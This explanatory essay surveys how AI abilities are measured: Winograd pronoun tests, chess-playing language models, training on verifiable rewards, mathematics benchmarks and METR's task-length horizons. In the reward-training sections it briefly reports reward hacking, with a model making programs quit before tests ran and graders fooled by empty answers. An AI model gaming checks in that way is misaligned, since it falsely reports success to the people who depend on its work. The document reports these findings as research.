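In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque turned Winograd's sentence about the city councilmen into a test of common sense. Its best-known item is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The program must say what "it" refers to. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Because the sentences come in such pairs, a program that always picks the nearer noun gets exactly half right.

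A language model can resolve "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large" without any rule about containers. A researcher replaces "it" with each candidate and compares the probabilities the model gives to the words that follow. If the model gives "large" a probability of 0.20 after "because the trophy is too" and 0.05 after "because the suitcase is too", its answer is the trophy.

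*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) collected the scores in this table. All but the first are for the standard set of 273 sentences.

| Year | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best of six entries in a competition, on 60 similar problems | 58% |
| 2018 | Rules combined with facts from web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Language model built for the test | 63.7% |
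| 2019 | GPT-2, with no special training | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT, Google's model, with extra training on pronouns | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with extra training on similar puzzles | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no special training | 88.3% |

People scored 92% on about half of these sentences. Most of the 2016 entrants had written down the knowledge needed for the published examples, and their programs did no better than chance on new ones. A later program that reasoned with explicit knowledge solved 84% of the sentences when people prepared them and the background facts by hand, but fewer than half when software had to process the sentences. The program reasoned well enough, but it was hard to give it the right information. Language models overcame this difficulty by learning from text.

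### How much came from word association

Levesque had tried to exclude sentences that word association could solve, but some remained. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a program can choose the roof without working out what happened. Other researchers found 37 sentences of this kind among the 273.

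Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, looked for subtler clues by removing the information a person would need. They cut the trophy sentence down to "because it is too large" and gave the model the same two options. A version of RoBERTa with extra training still chose correctly on 65% of such fragments, compared with 90% of the full sentences. If the model guessed at random whenever it had no clue, it answered about 30% of the fragments and 79% of the full sentences without guessing. By this rough estimate, association explains more than a third of its success beyond guessing.

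Elazar and colleagues also gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right, which lowered the 90% to 79%. Models without the extra training did no better than chance when scored this way. They concluded that much of the apparent common sense came from practice on thousands of similar puzzles. GPT-3's score counts against this, since the model had no such practice, but its training text included some of the test questions.

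Such leaks were common. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, note that one public collection of training text contains 58% of the Winograd sentences. When they reworded questions from WinoGrande, a larger and newer set, Llama 2 70B's score dropped from 78% to 70%. They found little sign that memorising had inflated the original scores. The new wording also changed which words the scoring compared, which may explain part of the drop.

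Levesque's collaborators, several of whom wrote the 2022 history, concluded that machines had beaten the test without acquiring dependable common sense. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense for these sentences because people do. Newell, Shaw and Simon had made the same assumption about chess and human thought. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of Levesque's collaborators that clever engineers would solve this narrow puzzle without addressing the general problem. Still, the models did more than match words, since they scored well above chance even after researchers had removed the obvious associations.

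### Well-read machines at the chessboard

The web contains the rules of chess, centuries of advice and millions of recorded games, so language models could discuss chess fluently, but many played it poorly. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had language models play 30 games each against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The models could ask for a picture of the board and a list of legal moves at any time. Models that answered without first reasoning at length won 0.7% of their games on average and lost 72% of them because they failed to follow the instructions, for example by repeatedly answering with something other than a legal move. Qwen2.5-Max followed the instructions but drew 29 of its 30 games, nearly all because it could not checkmate the random player within the 100-move limit.

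Reasoning models won 45% of their games on average, and OpenAI's o3 won all 30 at its medium setting. At a lower setting, o3 played a chess engine adjusted to various strengths and earned a rating of about 758 on chess.com's scale, which Kolasani and colleagues describe as slightly above the average for the site's players. In *ChessArena* (2026), none of 13 models beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players.

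In August 2025 Google's Kaggle platform held a knockout chess tournament for eight models from six companies. Chessdom reports that the models received the games as text and had no tools. In the final, o3 beat Grok 4 by four games to none. Magnus Carlsen, commenting on the match, estimated o3's rating at around 1200 and Grok 4's at around 800. The organisers also ran more than 40 games between each pair of models for a permanent ranking. By February 2026 two newer models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, led that ranking, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*.

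The latest ratings are much higher. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* puts Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243 on a scale like that of the website Lichess, or about 2130 on FIDE's scale. Carbon played only 13 games, so its Lichess-type rating could plausibly be between 2038 and 2449. Gemini 4 Argon was rated 2124 after six games. These models play roughly as well as Belle did in 1983, and far better than nearly all casual players. But a model rated 2130 would score only about one point in 550 games against a chess program rated 3230, if their ratings are comparable.

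### Legal moves in strange positions

A high rating against normal opponents also doesn't show whether a model has learned the rules or only what usually happens. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested this with three sets of 500 positions. They took the first set from well-known openings, generated the second by having a program play ten random moves for each side, and made the third by scattering the kings and up to ten other pieces a side across the board. The same rules apply in all three sets, but the models often broke them in unfamiliar positions.

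| Share of illegal moves | Known openings | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for Claude include replies that were not valid chess notation, which made up 14% of its replies overall. More importantly, the language models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so these are close to snap answers. When Pleiss and colleagues gave GPT-5 a moderate amount of reasoning, its average loss per move on the scattered positions fell by 65%. It still lost the equivalent of three pawns a move there, counting each illegal move as ten pawns, compared with about an eighth of a pawn in known openings.

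They argue that reasoning mainly helps models exploit what they have already seen, because the percentage improvement per token was much smaller in strange positions. But that conclusion depends on how improvement is measured. Measured in pawns, reasoning reduced GPT-5's losses more than ten times as much in the scattered positions as in the openings. The illegal moves are stronger evidence of a gap, because a player who has learned how a bishop moves can apply the rule on any board.

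### What the text leaves out

A chess program stores the exact position and has code that generates every legal move, but a language model has to work both out from text. In the usual notation for positions, "3p4" describes a row with three empty squares, a black pawn and four more empty squares. To check whether a rook can travel up the fourth column, the model has to find the fourth square of every row in the string.

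A network can learn to track the pieces on a chessboard. In 2024 Adam Karvonen trained a small model only on the text of chess games, then recovered the positions of the pieces from its internal numbers with about 99% accuracy. That is impressive for a text predictor, but a mistake about a single piece can lose a game.

Small errors compound when a language model looks ahead in words. If it has a 98% chance of updating the board correctly after each half-move, it will follow a line of eight half-moves correctly about 85% of the time, and 20 such lines correctly only about 4% of the time. A search program updates the board without error and can return to any earlier position exactly.

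Besides lacking search, general language models had far less high-quality chess training than a network that Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained in 2024. Its training data was ten million games with every position scored by Stockfish, and it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess without looking ahead. A language model that can run programs could use a chess engine or write one, so these tests measure only what it can do unaided.

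### Training against a checker

Imitating text teaches a model what people tend to write, mistakes included. From about 2024, developers added a second kind of training that rewards correct answers. It needs a verifiable reward, a signal from an automatic check such as a comparison with a known answer. The recipe that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its model R1 in January 2025 works like this:

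1. Take a problem that a program can check, such as a contest question with a numerical answer.
2. Have the model write several solutions, each with its own reasoning. Suppose it writes eight.
3. Run the checker. Suppose two solutions pass and earn 1, while six fail and earn 0.
4. Subtract the average, 0.25. The two that passed now have +0.75 and the others −0.25. DeepSeek also divides by the spread of the scores.
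5. Adjust the network so that every token in the successful solutions becomes more probable and every token in the others less so.
6. Repeat with many thousands of problems.

This method doesn't require showing the model how to reason. When DeepSeek applied it to a model that had only learned to predict text, the model's first-attempt score on a difficult American school contest rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. The model also began to write longer solutions and recheck its steps.

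If all eight solutions fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, much as DQN learned nothing from Montezuma's Revenge. The model therefore has to be good enough to succeed occasionally, an ability it gains by first learning to predict text. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that trained models did better on a single attempt, but that the original models caught up and often overtook them when both had hundreds of attempts. In those experiments, training had mostly made the models more reliable at finding solutions that the original models could already find.

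Mathematics and programming suit this method because they share several properties with chess.

| | Chess | Mathematics | Programming | Legal argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What checks an attempt? | The rules | A known answer or a proof checker | Tests that run the program | A judge, perhaps months later |
| Can the system retry freely? | Yes | Yes | Yes, on an isolated computer | Only in practice cases |
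| Where do new problems come from? | Playing itself | Textbooks, contests, other models | Existing software | Real disputes |
| Can a bad attempt pass? | No | Yes, by a lucky guess | Yes, if the tests miss a fault | Yes, if it is persuasive |

The last row matters because training rewards any answer that passes the check. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that learned, while training on programming tasks, to make the program quit before all the tests had run, which the checker counted as success.

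### From 5% to 97.6%

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark tests machines on original problems written by mathematicians, each with an answer that a program can verify. Its hardest set, Tier 4, had 50 research-level problems when it launched in July 2025, and the best system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The two scores come from different versions of the benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems. Even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a perfect solver would have scored about 58%, so the corrections cannot account for most of the rise. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and had access to many of the problems, though Epoch kept some back. A correct final answer also does not prove that the reasoning was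 sound. Despite these limitations, the machines had probably improved enormously.

### Does checkability decide what falls first?

Narayanan suggests in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that machines are worse at legal reasoning than at chess because they cannot write millions of legal arguments and immediately learn which ones are good. In 2025 Jason Wei, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, proposed a similar "verifier's law", which holds that AI can learn a task more easily when the result is easier to check. Under this law, the easiest tasks to learn have an agreed right answer, quick checks that have little error and can run in huge numbers, and scores that separate better attempts from worse ones.

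If this explanation is right, machines should master checkable tasks first, whether or not people find them hard. A rough test is to compare one example of each combination: checkable or not, and hard or easy for people.

| | Automatic check | No automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard for most people** | Research mathematics with a single answer: nearly all of Tier 4 solved by 2026 | Legal reasoning: unsolved, in Narayanan's view |
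| **Easy for most people** | Simple robot tasks in a simulator: 35% success for GPT-6 Astra | Conversation: fluent by about 2022 |

The top row fits the prediction. The bottom row contradicts it, because Astra usually failed at tasks such as having a robot take a cube out of a cup, even though a simulator can check the result automatically. A reasonable explanation is that nobody had trained Astra on these tasks. If so, a checker helps only if developers use it and the system sometimes succeeds. The same explanation accounts for why language models were poor at chess, the most checkable task of all. Programs could check mathematical proofs as early as the 1960s, but machines still took more than half a century to become good at research problems.

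Conversation is a harder case for the theory that machines master tasks whose results can be checked automatically. GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs in 2020 after learning only to predict text. ChatGPT, released in 2022, also learned from people's rankings of its answers, but no program could certify that a reply was tactful or clear. Next-word predictions can be checked automatically, but that check measures how well the model imitates text. If it counted, almost anything that people have recorded in quantity would be checkable, and the theory would no longer distinguish writing an essay from solving an equation.

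Checkability seems to matter most when a model has to go beyond its examples. A model can learn to write a competent essay by imitating existing ones, but imitation helps less with a problem nobody has solved. A checker can reward a better solution than any in the training data, as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero. This would explain why fluent writing arrived early and why expert mathematics improved so quickly once the new training began.

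As with Erdil's forecasts, the abundance of written material in mathematics and programming is another possible explanation. AI companies also have strong reasons to work on both subjects. A cleaner test would keep the subject the same and change only how the work is checked. METR has compared automatic tests with human judgement on the same programming tasks.

### Grading without an answer key

Developers have tried to extend the method to tasks without an automatic check by having one model grade another. Overall marks are unreliable, so researchers break the judgement into smaller questions. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI had a model write a grading guide for each medical question, using a reference answer. A guide might require a reply to name the likely diagnosis and warn against a dangerous drug combination. A second model checked each reply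 against the guide, and the result served as the reward. On a test of health conversations, the best model trained this way scored up to 28% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on overall marks.

Vijay Viswanathan and colleagues used checklists written by one model to teach another to follow instructions. They reported gains of three to six percentage points on three tests, which are useful but much smaller than the gains in mathematics. In both studies, models also judged some of the results, and they could favour the same style of answer that the training favoured.

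Models have achieved stronger results with written proofs. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The contest requires full proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and human graders mark them. DeepSeek later trained one model to grade proofs and used its marks to train another model to write proofs. Using a large amount of computing, the resulting system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. So an automatic check isn't strictly necessary, at least where experts largely agree on what counts as correct.

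A model that serves as judge can also be easy to fool. Yulai Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that several models asked to check replies against a correct answer often accepted ones that contained only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". A system in training will find such loopholes if they earn rewards. Developers can close the loopholes they know about, but they can't list every way to get a judge model to accept an answer without doing the task.

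### Questions that people found obvious

A model's average score doesn't show how uneven its abilities can be. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 22 models judge what other people want, see, know and believe. The models ranged from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4 Fast and Kimi K2. The test has about 8,500 multiple-choice questions of 46 types, adapted mostly from psychology experiments. Two trained annotators independently answered most of the questions, which shows how far people agree.

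| Type of question | Agreement between annotators | Average score of the models |
|---|---|---|
| One person has several desires | 100% | about 95% |
| Two people like different foods | 100% | about 60% |
| What someone else can see in a picture | 94% | below 30% |

The question about food comes from an experiment with toddlers, who learn before age two that someone else may enjoy a food they dislike. The annotators agreed on every question of this type, but the models got about 40% of them wrong. For the questions about what others can see, Tong and colleagues mention complete agreement in their discussion, but their table gives the 94% shown here.

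The averages include weak models from 2023, but newer ones had gaps too. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on questions about hidden emotions but only 62% on questions about whether a person who has not seen something can know about it. Children usually master the second kind first. Tong and colleagues see this as a form of Moravec's paradox. These failures are exceptions, however, because on most types of question the models' scores roughly matched the level of agreement among annotators.

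The test also instructed the models to answer without reasoning, as the chess study largely did. Training with verifiable rewards improves reasoning most, so models might do much better if allowed to reason. The results still matter for anyone who relies on quick answers, because a person who can answer a subtle question about hidden feelings would almost never miss the easier one.

Language models' uneven skill makes it hard for users to predict where a model will fail. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business tasks to 758 consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. On tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and produced better results. The researchers also designed a task of similar difficulty that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. On that task, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer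 than those without it.

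## Measuring progress by the length of tasks, 2019–2026

In March 2025 Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, proposed measuring AI systems by the time a skilled person needs to do the same tasks, a more familiar unit than rating or index points. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

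The time horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as one long task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

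Measuring tasks by how long they take people also lets researchers put very easy and very hard tests on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that no single benchmark had questions easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs.

### From human times to a horizon

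METR estimates a model's horizon in five steps:

1. **Collect tasks.** Most involve software, machine learning or computer security, and a program can score them all. The shortest take a person a second or so. In one of the longest, which Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, describes, the programmer has to match payments that arrive from different time zones in different currencies. Experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.
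2. **Time people.** METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the geometric mean is two hours. For some tasks METR has to use an expert's estimate instead.
3. **Run the model.** The model makes six attempts at each task in a standard kind of harness. Reviewers then look for runs in which it gained credit by exploiting a fault in the scoring.
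4. **Fit a curve.** A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
5. **Read off the horizon.** This is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve again has the shape of the Elo formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log2(h / t).

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* is the slope. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%. The average slope in METR's data is about 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

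Suppose a model has a two-hour horizon. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so the right-hand side is −1.2 and the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^1.2) ≈ 23%.

The same formula gives the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and ln(4) is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the task has to be about a fifth as long, or 24 minutes.

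### A constant risk of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simpler model in 2025. He supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, counted in human working time. The chance of success then falls by half with every additional horizon's worth of work, as a radioactive material decays by half over each half-life:

p = 2^(−t/h).

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* notes that a rule like this follows if longer tasks have more steps and the agent must get every step right. The table compares the two models for a two-hour horizon.

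| Length of task for a person | METR's logistic curve, slope 0.6 | Ord's constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

Ord's model predicts more success on short tasks, giving an 80% horizon of 39 minutes instead of 24, and much less on long ones. It fits at least one important result badly. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Ord's formula would put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes, and a logistic curve with the usual slope at about 58.

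A likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary a great deal in how hard they are for a machine. If a model fails some short tasks and easily completes some long ones, its success rate falls slowly as length increases. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

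How much a second attempt helps depends on how success is spread across tasks. If a model had a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task, two attempts would give a 75% chance of at least one success. If it always completed a third of the tasks, never completed another third and had a 50% chance on the rest, two attempts would give only about 58% on average. A 50% horizon describes a mixture of reliable successes and reliable failures, and the user may not know in advance which kind of task they have.

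### From seconds to hours

METR's original chart showed horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. GPT-2 managed tasks of about two seconds. In January 2026 METR released a larger set of 228 tasks, up from 170, and retested 14 models. The figures below for GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 come from the original set, and the rest come from the larger one.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
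|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
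| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | added in May 2026 | at least 16 hours | too uncertain to give |

METR fits an exponential trend because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But the growth rate depends on the period and the set of tasks.

| Period | Doubling time, first set | Doubling time, second set |
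|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days, using old figures for the three earliest models |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

Horizons that double every 196 days grow about 3.6-fold in a year, while those that double every 89 days grow about 17-fold. Changing the tasks made growth look faster because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

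The most recent figures are also the least certain. The second set has 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it completes to estimate the model's horizon, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest. Its horizon could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, a range that covers more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months.

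METR first estimated Opus 4.6 at about 14 and a half hours, then corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The table's figures for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 predate this correction, so the most recent of them may be somewhat high. By May 2026, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The scale has no upper limit, but the test was close to saturation.

### Beyond software

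In July 2025 METR looked for similar trends in other kinds of work, using nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's driver-assistance system.

| Kind of task | 50% horizon | Rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics and science questions | roughly 50 to 200 minutes | doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using websites and other programs on a computer | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
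| Driving | measured by a different method | about 0.6 doublings a year |

The results suggest that METR's software tasks were not unusual among tests of intellectual work. Models were about two years behind at using a computer. Part of the problem was inaccurate mouse clicks, which accounted for 75% of the failures examined in the original OSWorld paper. Progress since then seems to have kept pace. By the usual formula, Claude Opus 4.8's success rate on the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0 suggests a horizon of about 20 minutes, though this conversion is rough because the tasks and scoring differ from METR's.

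Driving improved much more slowly. At 0.6 doublings a year, performance doubles about every 20 months and improves eightfold in five years. A horizon that doubles every four months would grow about 33,000-fold over the same period. The driving trend is based on Tesla's system, which needs a driver to supervise it, so it doesn't describe driverless taxis.

METR left out benchmarks where human time was too weak a guide to difficulty for machines. It required the odds of failure to rise at least 1.28-fold with each doubling of task length for at least half the models tested. Questions about videos failed this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, its success would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. METR suspected that questions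 about long videos seldom need many more steps than questions about short ones. A person who can skip through an hour-long video also doesn't need an hour to answer a question about it.

Price was no better as a measure of difficulty for models. On a set of real freelance programming jobs, a job's price had no significant correlation with whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. A study that measures progress by task length must therefore first show that longer tasks are harder for models.

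METR treated each benchmark's result as noisy. Many benchmarks had no measured human times. For school mathematics contests, the lead researcher, Thomas Kwa, estimated how long a strong student would spend on each question, and for another mathematics test he tried some of the problems himself. Some websites published only a model's overall score, which is not enough to work out both its horizon and the slope of its curve, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6 in those cases. On a set of programming contest questions, the true slope was much steeper, and the assumption made o4-mini's horizon look far too long.

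The selection of benchmark tasks raises a more basic concern. Researchers prefer tasks that are easy to score, and they may also choose subjects in which they expect models to improve soon. METR pointed out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks barely test. It found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but it had chosen only from fields that someone had already decided to measure.

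### Messy tasks

In their 2025 study, Kwa, West and colleagues tried to find out how much the tidiness of their tasks mattered. They listed 16 "messiness factors", which were features they expected to make real work harder for AI agents, and gave each task one point for every factor it had.

| Aspect of the task | Features that each add a point |
|---|---|
| Origin | It comes from real life; the situation is new |
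| Cost of mistakes | Resources are limited; the setting is hard to reset; some errors are irreversible |
| Changing conditions | The setting changes by itself; events need coordinating in real time; an opponent exploits weak choices |
| Goals and feedback | Scoring is not fully automatic; the scoring rule is not explicit; the task supplies no way to check the work; the effect of a decision is hard to isolate; the solution has to work beyond the cases given |
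| Demands on the agent | It has to find missing information; it has to improve its skills; it has to modify itself |

Many of these features also distinguish tidying a kitchen from playing chess. A game of chess would get one point for having an opponent and perhaps another for the clock, while tidying a stranger's kitchen would get a point for most of the features in the second and fourth rows.

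METR's longer tasks averaged 3.2 points out of 16, and none had more than eight. The researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15. After they allowed for how long each task takes a person, each extra point went with a drop of about eight percentage points in the models' average success rate.

The researchers then divided the tasks into a messier half and a tidier half. Models had lower success rates on the messier half, but those rates had not clearly risen more slowly than on the tidier half. This is evidence against the idea that all the progress came from tidy tasks. It is much weaker evidence about very messy work, because even the messier half consisted of computer tasks that a program could score. Work in a kitchen or on a research project could easily have more messiness points than any task in the set, and nobody knows whether the same trend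 holds there.

### Tidy tasks and unusual people

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He notes that METR itself listed several ways in which its tasks differ from real ones. Programs score METR's tasks, so the tasks leave less room for value judgements. They don't involve other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences.

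METR largely agrees. It says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and have results that no formula can score. It also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The evidence on messiness partly answers Witkin, since it suggests that the trend is not limited to METR's tidiest tasks. But it doesn't support using the chart to predict when AI will automate a whole occupation.

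Witkin's other main complaint is that METR timed a very small and biased group of people. Most were graduates of leading universities, with about five years' relevant experience on average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically had about four human attempts per task, and that for 29% of tasks it used an expert's estimate because it lacked valid measurements.

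METR's estimates of how long tasks take people could be too low or too high. It counts only successful attempts, which can make a task look shorter if slower people gave up. But its contractors were new to each task, and when METR had contractors fix problems in its own software, they took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and says its figures probably overstate the time a professional familiar with the project would need.

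If every recorded human time were twice the true time, correcting the error would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. The trend would change only if the error grew or shrank with task length. That is a real possibility, because METR timed people on most short tasks but estimated the times for most long ones. If the estimates for the longest tasks were twice the true times, the newest models would appear one doubling too far ahead, or about four months at recent rates. That error would be noticeable, but small compared with the growth in horizons from seconds to hours.

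### Why 50%?

Marcus praised the care that went into METR's tasks but thought the chart's premise was flawed. He objected to measuring difficulty by human time and to using a 50% success rate as the standard. People usually want software to work more than half the time. A payment system that handled only half its transactions correctly would be useless, though a programmer might still find it worthwhile to ask a model for a draft that works half the time.

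The reported horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. With a slope of 0.6, the formula gives a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% a horizon of 24 minutes at 80% and about 36 seconds at 99%. Claude Opus 4.5's first results showed an even larger gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, and its 80% horizon was no longer than that of some older models.

METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to show a similar trend. It also says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short. If two tasks in every hundred were impossible because of a mistake in the instructions, no model could succeed more than 98% of the time, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

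The reply is convincing about measurement, but the practical problem remains. A curve fitted mainly to tasks that agents complete about half the time is a poor guide to rare failures. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know how often it fails at the kind of work it will be doing and how much harm the failures would do.

### When equal steps are unequal

METR's chart gives the same vertical distance to every tenfold increase in task length. This would be a fair picture of progress if a tenfold increase always made tasks harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models.

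In METR's formula, difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to curve and estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results on it. They found that difficulty rose steadily for most task lengths but hardly at all between about two and 30 minutes. So raising the horizon from three to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

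They checked this by repeatedly setting aside about a fifth of the task families, fitting the curves to the rest and predicting the results on the tasks left out. Their two versions did better than METR-style curves on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 period. For most individual models, the difference was too small to be sure of.

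These results also help to support METR's broader conclusion. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizons grew exponentially, and for the strongest models their curves were nearly identical to the usual ones. They also estimated each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR may therefore have charted models' ability at software tasks well but slightly mislabelled the units. That error matters more to readers who interpret a particular horizon as a number of minutes than to those who only want to know whether models are improving.

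The finding is also a reason for caution about extending the chart, because nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising steadily for tasks that take people weeks or months. If it levels off, a small improvement in models could lengthen the horizon enormously. If it rises more steeply, progress could seem to stall even while models keep getting better.

### Longer tasks and harder judgements

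METR needed longer tasks to measure the newest models and less tidy ones to answer its critics. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new evidence, focusing on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the original ones.

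*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could finish was still doubling, roughly every 3.6 months.

The reported figures are plausible given the earlier ones. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra's horizon is nearly 700 times GPT-4's, or 9.4 doublings in about three and a half years. That is one doubling every 4.4 months, close to the 131 days that METR had measured from 2023 onwards. A doubling time of 3.6 months would fit the faster growth since 2024. However, the sets of tasks differ, and a week-long horizon depends heavily on estimates of how long people would take to do the tasks.

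Results on the open-ended tasks were very different. These tasks, such as choosing a new direction for research, have no verifiable reward because success is hard to define or slow to confirm.

In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of them useful. METR's staff design such tests for a living, so their standard is high, and a design can fall short of it without being worthless. The result would be easier to interpret alongside scores for people given the same instructions and time. Another task, grading philosophical arguments, did allow a direct comparison with people, and the models did worse.

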